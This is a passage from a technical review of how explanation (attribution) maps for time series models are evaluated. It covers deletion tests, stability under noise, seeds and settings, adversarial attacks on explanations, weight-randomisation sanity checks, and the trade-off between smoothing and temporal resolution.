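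These datasets are simple, and both networks were at least 90% accurate on almost all of them, so a failure to learn the task cannot explain the conflict. Neither test is clearly at fault, because the answer key marks the whole pattern, while a network may need only part of it. To distinguish a 30-step shift from a 60-step one, a network could look only at where the shift starts and ends. A map that marked only those two points would accurately reflect the network but miss most of the answer key.

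### Two studies of forecasting models

Deletion tests on forecasting models have the same problems and one more, because recent values usually matter most. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) proposes a method that scores the past 128 time steps, called lags, for each of 72 forecast steps by tracking how far the model's internal representation moves each time the input window advances by one step. The test replaces the top-scored lags with the dataset average. A forecast step passes if the forecast changes by at least a set fraction, and by at least a set multiple of the change from replacing random or low-scored lags. The table gives the share of forecast steps that pass.

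| Dataset | Random scores | Attention | Integrated Gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (industrial) | 13.9% | 21.8% | 83.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Exchange rates | 17.3% | 13.3% | 83.8% | 67.6% | 88.9% |
| Influenza | 17.0% | 15.6% | 76.1% | 44.4% | 67.1% |
| Weather | 7.4% | 54.2% | 48.5% | 64.8% | 96.3% |

The best method changes with the dataset. TimeSHAP ties for first on ETTh1 but falls far behind Integrated Gradients on influenza, and Integrated Gradients comes fourth on weather. Attention clearly beats random scores on weather but does worse than random on exchange rates. A benchmark with only one of these datasets would have given a misleading ranking.

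NVExplain's own results may not reflect the model at all. The printed formula scores lag j by the weighted sum of the latest j movements. No movement is negative, so the score can only grow as j increases, and the lags rank in the same order for every series, forecast step and model. Li and colleagues describe the resulting map as concentrating on recent lags. If the code ranks lags in the fixed order that the formula implies, a rule that always picks the same end of the window achieved the 96.3% pass rate on weather. A variant that fits local linear formulas to the model's actual forecasts passed 17 to 29 percentage points less often on three of the datasets. The comparison needs a control that ranks lags from newest to oldest, because without one a high pass rate may only show that forecasts depend on the latest values.

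Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, studied a convolutional network that forecasts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90. The network covers 174,685 series, one for each item in each store. For a random sample of 30 series, Kechyn masked the input positions from most to least important. A second test started from a neutral input and revealed the positions in the same order. In both tests, Kechyn measured how much the results differed from those of a random order.

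The average gap was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, both significantly different from zero. Over five random draws of the background data, the average gap stayed between 0.216 and 0.263 for deletion and between 0.269 and 0.284 for insertion. The gaps varied much more between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps are normally distributed, the map does worse than a random order for about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Kechyn likewise treats the result as evidence about the method across many series, not about every individual forecast.

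The deletion and insertion tests may not cover the explanations that Kechyn proposes. The proposed method reveals groups of inputs, such as the recent trend and the promotions, in a fixed order, and credits each group with the resulting change in the forecast. The contributions add up to the difference from a neutral forecast, but each group's share depends on the order and on the neutral values. Kechyn adopted this method because positive and negative SHAP scores within a group can nearly cancel when summed. The tests rank single positions and use randomly drawn SHAP background data, so they appear to test the SHAP scores and not the group contributions. They also compare the ranking only with a random order, which a ranking by recency might also beat.

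## How stable the maps are

A map can pass a deletion test and still change when the analyst produces it again. Five things can differ between two maps of the same patient, and each corresponds to a separate kind of stability:

- *Noise in the input.* A monitor records a heart rate of 81 instead of 80.
- *The random seed.* KernelSHAP, LIME, FIT, Extrmask and TIMING draw random numbers, so two runs on the same patient can give different scores. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion with a fixed value draw none. Nor does Dynamask, which starts every search from a mask of 0.5.
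- *The settings.* Two analysts choose different penalty weights, window lengths or numbers of samples.
- *The replacement rule.* One analyst fills gaps with zeros and another with averages.
- *The time window.* An hour passes, and the analyst explains the latest 48 hours, 47 of which were already in the previous map.

A stable map can still be wrong, and on the State data a map that never changed could even score well. If the published transition table is correct, the hidden process spends 90% of its steps in the second state, where feature 3 determines the label. A fixed map that marks feature 3 at every step would have an AUP and an AUR of 0.90. Crabbé and van der Schaar reported an AUP of 0.88 and an AUR of 0.70 for Dynamask.

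### Measuring the effect of noise

*XTSC-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of time series classifiers, uses *maximum sensitivity*. Let E(x) be the map for a series x, and let r be the largest amount of noise that the test allows. The measure is

Sens_max = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars give the size of a table, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The printed formula omits them around the noise, so taken literally it would let the noise lower a reading by any amount. The benchmark also reports average sensitivity, the mean change over the noisy series. An analyst can try only a sample of noisy series, so the computed maximum is a lower limit on the true one.

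The table applies the measure to the model that outputs hour 3 minus hour 2, for the heart rates 80, 80, 120 and 118. The noise may change each reading by up to 1 beat.

| Method | Scores for hours 2 and 3 | Largest change in the map | As a share of the map's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | −80, 120 | 1.4 | 1% |
| Occlusion with the previous value | 0, 40 | 2.8 | 7% |

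Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the sensitivity by ten without changing the relative importance of the inputs, so sensitivities can be compared across methods only after dividing each one by the size of its map. For a linear model, the plain gradient has a sensitivity of zero because the gradient is the same for every input.

*XTSC-Bench* assumes that the noise leaves the model's output roughly unchanged, since a map should change when the prediction does. But a correct map may have to change even when the output doesn't. Suppose the alarm model, which responds to a heart rate above 100 at hour 3 or hour 4, receives 120 at hour 3 and 99.5 at hour 4, and the replacement value is 80. Hour 3 alone causes the alarm and has a Shapley value of 1. If noise raises hour 4 to 100.5, the alarm stays on, but each hour now has a Shapley value of ½. A method whose map didn't reflect this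 change would be more stable but less faithful.

### What the noise tests found

According to Baer and colleagues, Mercier and colleagues compared attribution methods on time series using several measures, including sensitivity, and found no method consistently best on all of them. Menadjiev and colleagues report maximum sensitivity for their own method, GRAIL, but not for the other eight methods in the table, which include Dynamask, TimeSHAP, WindowSHAP, TS-MULE and LIMESegment. The main experiments in the Dynamask, Extrmask and TIMING papers do not measure sensitivity.

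GRAIL's results show that maps can sometimes be made more stable with almost no change in faithfulness. GRAIL redraws absent regions with a Gaussian process, whose kernel setting determines how smooth the redrawn curves are. On 120 heartbeats, the smoothest kernel was the least stable, with a sensitivity of 0.908, compared with 0.719 and 0.744 for two rougher ones. Faithfulness, measured by removing and redrawing regions, was almost the same for all three (0.831, 0.828 and 0.841). On the engine-sensor dataset FordA, a version built from fixed frequency bands cut the sensitivity from 0.39 to 0.21, but the smoothest kernel remained the most faithful.

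On heartbeat data, the fast network that imitates GRAIL's scores was more stable than GRAIL but less faithful. Its sensitivity was 0.37, against 0.76 for GRAIL, and its faithfulness was 0.556, against 0.828. On a second ECG dataset, the network again had lower sensitivity (0.05 against 0.22) and lower faithfulness (0.381 against 0.657). A network that smooths over differences between patients would produce this pattern. On two artificial datasets, the network was less stable than GRAIL, with sensitivities of 1.00 against 0.68 and 1.07 against 0.85.

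Some studies use "robustness" to mean something other than stable maps. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) measures how far the model's score drops on average when the analyst corrupts the top-scored readings, and how much the drop varies from series to series. If one method always causes a drop of 0.4 and another causes 0.8 for half the patients and 0 for the rest, the averages are equal, but a doctor could rely only on the first. This measures how consistent a method's faithfulness is across series, and a method could do well on it even if its maps changed with every run. According to Baer and colleagues, Turbé and colleagues (2023) add altered series to the model's training, which makes deletion tests more reliable but does not compare maps either.

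### Noise chosen by an attacker

Random noise rarely finds the worst case, but an attacker can search for it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) studies an attacker who picks both a target class and a reference map. The attacker looks for an altered series that meets three conditions:

1. No reading differs from the original by more than ε.
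2. The classifier predicts the target class.
3. The map is as close as possible to the reference map.

The same formula covers two kinds of deception. If the target is the original class and the reference is a misleading map, the attack changes the explanation but not the prediction. If the target is a new class and the reference is the original map, the prediction changes while the explanation stays the same.

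When a map is very stable, an attacker can easily change the prediction without changing the map. Suppose a mortality model multiplies each of 1,488 rescaled readings by +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get the log-odds of death, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. Shifting every reading by 0.1 in the direction that raises the risk adds 1,488 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1.49 to the log-odds. This raises a predicted risk of 0.30 to 0.65, so the model now predicts death. The gradient of the log-odds is always the table of weights, so a plain gradient map would not change.

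### Randomising the model's weights

A map should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing a trained network's weights with random values and comparing the maps before and after. It randomises the layers cumulatively, or one layer at a time while leaving the others as trained. The gradient map for the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. A method that marked the spikes in a series without using the model would return the same map and fail the test.

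*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapts the cumulative version to time series, starting from the output layer. Its score is

S = −(1/N) × Σ Σ SSIM(original map, map after randomising i layers) / L

where the sums run over N series and L layers. SSIM measures how similar two maps are in their local patterns, and equals 1 for identical maps. If the similarities after randomising one, two and three layers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is −0.6. A score of −1 means that the map never changed. The study notes that maps can stay stable even as the network's accuracy falls. It compared nine methods on six measures, including this one, and none was best on all six.

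Failing the test doesn't prove that a method ignores the model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the original experiments used unsigned scores. If randomising the model swaps scores of +1 and −1, the signed map changes completely but the absolute values stay the same.

How much a map differs from that of a random network also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects, a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise each. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation, a variant that alters the backward pass, both gave maps clearly different from those of a random network. Heartbeat recordings resemble the harder case of an image with one object. Almost all the variation lies in the QRS spike, so a random network may respond to it too, and a correct map of the trained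 network could look much like the random network's.

Crabbé and van der Schaar left such checks of Dynamask to future work, and the main experiments on Extrmask and TIMING do not include them. For methods that train an explainer on one model, such as TimeX, TimeX++ and GRAIL's fast network, the analyst must retrain the explainer after randomising the model, because the map cannot change if the old explainer is kept. Menadjiev and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to retrain their fast network to run the test. The result would be informative for TimeX++, because its ECG maps stayed fairly accurate even without the part of the loss that involves the model.

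### Agreement between Dynamask's operators

Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted masks to 100 State series with each of Dynamask's three operators and counted the readings on which two masks agreed.

| Operators | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Gaussian blur and moving average | 85% |
| Gaussian blur and past average | 80% |
| Moving average and past average | 80% |

The masks also found the relevant readings about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both the blur and the moving average and 0.86 for the past average.

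Most readings are irrelevant, so even unrelated masks often agree. Two random masks that each mark a third of the readings would agree on about 56% of them (1/9 marked by both and 4/9 by neither). If Dynamask's masks also marked a third, 85% agreement would mean that 78% of the readings marked by one mask were also marked by the other, and 80% agreement would mean 70%.

Random masks are a weak comparison, though. If the published transition table is correct, the answer keys for two unrelated State series would agree on 88% of readings, because feature 3 is the relevant one nine times out of ten in both. If the two states were equally common, the figure would be 67%. Agreement of 80% to 85% between operators could therefore be higher or lower than agreement between two different series. Comparing masks from different series under one operator would settle this, but the paper does not report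 that comparison.

The State data also suit the operators because the readings vary from step to step. In a MIMIC-III record with long runs of repeated values, all three operators leave much of the input unchanged. Their masks could then agree because all three operators fail to perturb the same values.

### Sensitivity to settings

Extrmask's loss has one weight for the size of the mask and another for the size of the replacement values. The State experiments in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* varied both weights. Each cell gives AUP and then AUR, averaged over five runs.

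| Replacement weight | Mask weight 0.1 | Mask weight 1 | Mask weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.30 / 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.65 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.27 |

Raising the mask weight from 1 to 10 while the replacement weight stays at 1 cuts precision from 0.89 to 0.30, slightly below the 0.33 that random scores would get. This is probably due to the loophole in which the replacement network copies the input. When the mask weight is ten times the replacement weight, copying adds much less to the loss than marking readings does, so the search marks few, if any. Recall is very low in all three cells of the table where the mask weight exceeds the replacement weight. Raising both weights to 10 gives a precision of 0.99 but a recall of 0.26.

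The State data has labels for the inputs that matter, so an analyst can check which weights work. Hospital records have no such labels, and a collapsed mask can still reproduce the prediction because the network fills in the missing values. An analyst can detect the collapse by replacing the unmarked readings with zeros and running the model again.

TIMING varies much less. Jang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of the number and length of the fixed segments. On MIMIC-III, CPD ranged from 0.345 to 0.366 with zeros as replacements and from 0.173 to 0.177 with averages. The paper's text lists the differences as 0.019 and 0.04, but the table's figures give 0.021 and 0.004. The range with zeros is small, but it spans nearly all of TIMING's gain over Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.342. The lowest score came from fixing 10 segments of at most 10 hours each. That fixes no more than 100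 of the 1,536 readings, so the method is almost the same as Integrated Gradients.

The maps can change even when CPD stays steady. If a model averages two identical copies of a lactate value, at hours 10 and 11, one setting might rank hour 10 first and another might rank hour 11 first. Removing either copy changes the prediction by the same amount, so both maps get the same CPD.

### Random draws

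Methods that estimate their scores from random samples become more stable as the sample grows. Menadjiev and colleagues measured this for GRAIL on one artificial series, varying only the number of random orders in which it restores regions. With 128 orders, the typical error was about 14% of the average absolute score, and the ranking of regions correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from the largest sample. The error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so 512 orders would bring it to about 7%.

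TIMING's random segments create the same kind of error. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the correct Integrated Gradients score at x = 2 is 1. If TIMING computes gradients at 50 points along the path and holds the reading fixed at 60% of them, about 20 gradients remain. These equal 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so the score depends on how many remain from each half. Its standard deviation across seeds is about 0.17, and quadrupling the number of points would halve this.

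The published results for Extrmask give the spread of test scores but not of the maps. On MIMIC-III, after the top 20% of readings were deleted, the standard deviation of the cross-entropy over five folds was 0.057 with the two-way replacement network, 0.017 with the forward-only network and 0.015 with plain zeros. The two-way network is more flexible and may make the results less repeatable, although differences between folds also contribute to these figures.

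### Maps of a moving window

When a monitoring system explains a new window every hour, a reading's position in the window changes, so the analyst should compare scores for the same clock hour. Grouping hours can change even these scores. Suppose two-hour groups start at the beginning of each four-hour window, and the model's output is still the jump from hour 2 to hour 3. In the window from hour 1 to hour 4, hours 2 and 3 are in different groups, and hour 2 scores −40 with a replacement value of zero. One hour later, the groups are hours 2–3 and 4–5, and hour 2 scores +20, although neither the jump nor the model has changed.

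Li and colleagues examined a forecasting model over successive windows, but they measured the stability of the model's internal representation, not of the maps. They added small noise to the input and divided the change in the representation by the size of the noise. This ratio averaged 0.368 on ETTh1 and below 0.02 on the other three datasets. Although the representation was least stable on ETTh1, NVExplain's deletion test had its highest pass rate there, 99.1%.

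They also measured how much neighbouring scores vary within a single map on the weather data, and found 0.474 for TimeSHAP and 0.010 for NVExplain. This measures smoothness, but a smooth map may still differ from the next window's map. NVExplain's printed formula ranks the lags in the same order for every series, so we can learn little about the model from its smoothness.

### The resolution that stability costs

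The only drawback of averaging over random draws, as in GRAIL, is computing time, because more draws bring the scores closer to a fixed target. Averaging over altered inputs, as in SmoothGrad, changes the target. In the alarm example with heart rates of 120 and 99.5, suppose the analyst averages over noisy copies of the series, with noise drawn uniformly between −1 and +1. Hour 4 then exceeds 100 in a quarter of the copies, and the averaged Shapley values are 0.875 and 0.125. A change of half a beat shifts each of these scores by at most 0.125, but the scores blur the threshold at 100 and match neither of the two exact explanations.

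Averaging over overlapping windows blurs the map in time. Suppose only one hour matters. The analyst moves a six-hour window one hour at a time and gives each hour the average score of the windows that cover it. An hour next to the important one shares five of its six windows, so it gets 83% of the top score despite having no effect. An hour three steps away still gets 50%.

Smoothness penalties make brief events harder to find. Crabbé and van der Schaar set the weight of Dynamask's jump penalty to 1 on the State data and to 0 on MIMIC-III. With a weight of 1, if the hidden state changes for a single step and then changes back, a correct mask has to raise one feature and lower another for that step, which adds 4 to the loss. A mask that ignores the change avoids this penalty but gets one prediction wrong. If the original probability at that step was 0.8, the error would outweigh the penalty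 only if the probability with the mask applied fell below about 0.004. So the search will usually smooth over a one-step change at this weight, even when the model responds to it.

Grouping readings hides which one within a group is important. It also leaves the map sensitive to where the group boundaries fall. Menadjiev and colleagues found that shifting the series in time affected GRAIL most because its regions lie on a fixed grid. In hospital monitoring, an analyst can reduce this sensitivity by tying the groups to clock time, such as midnight to 6 a.m., so that only the groups at the two ends of the window change as it advances.
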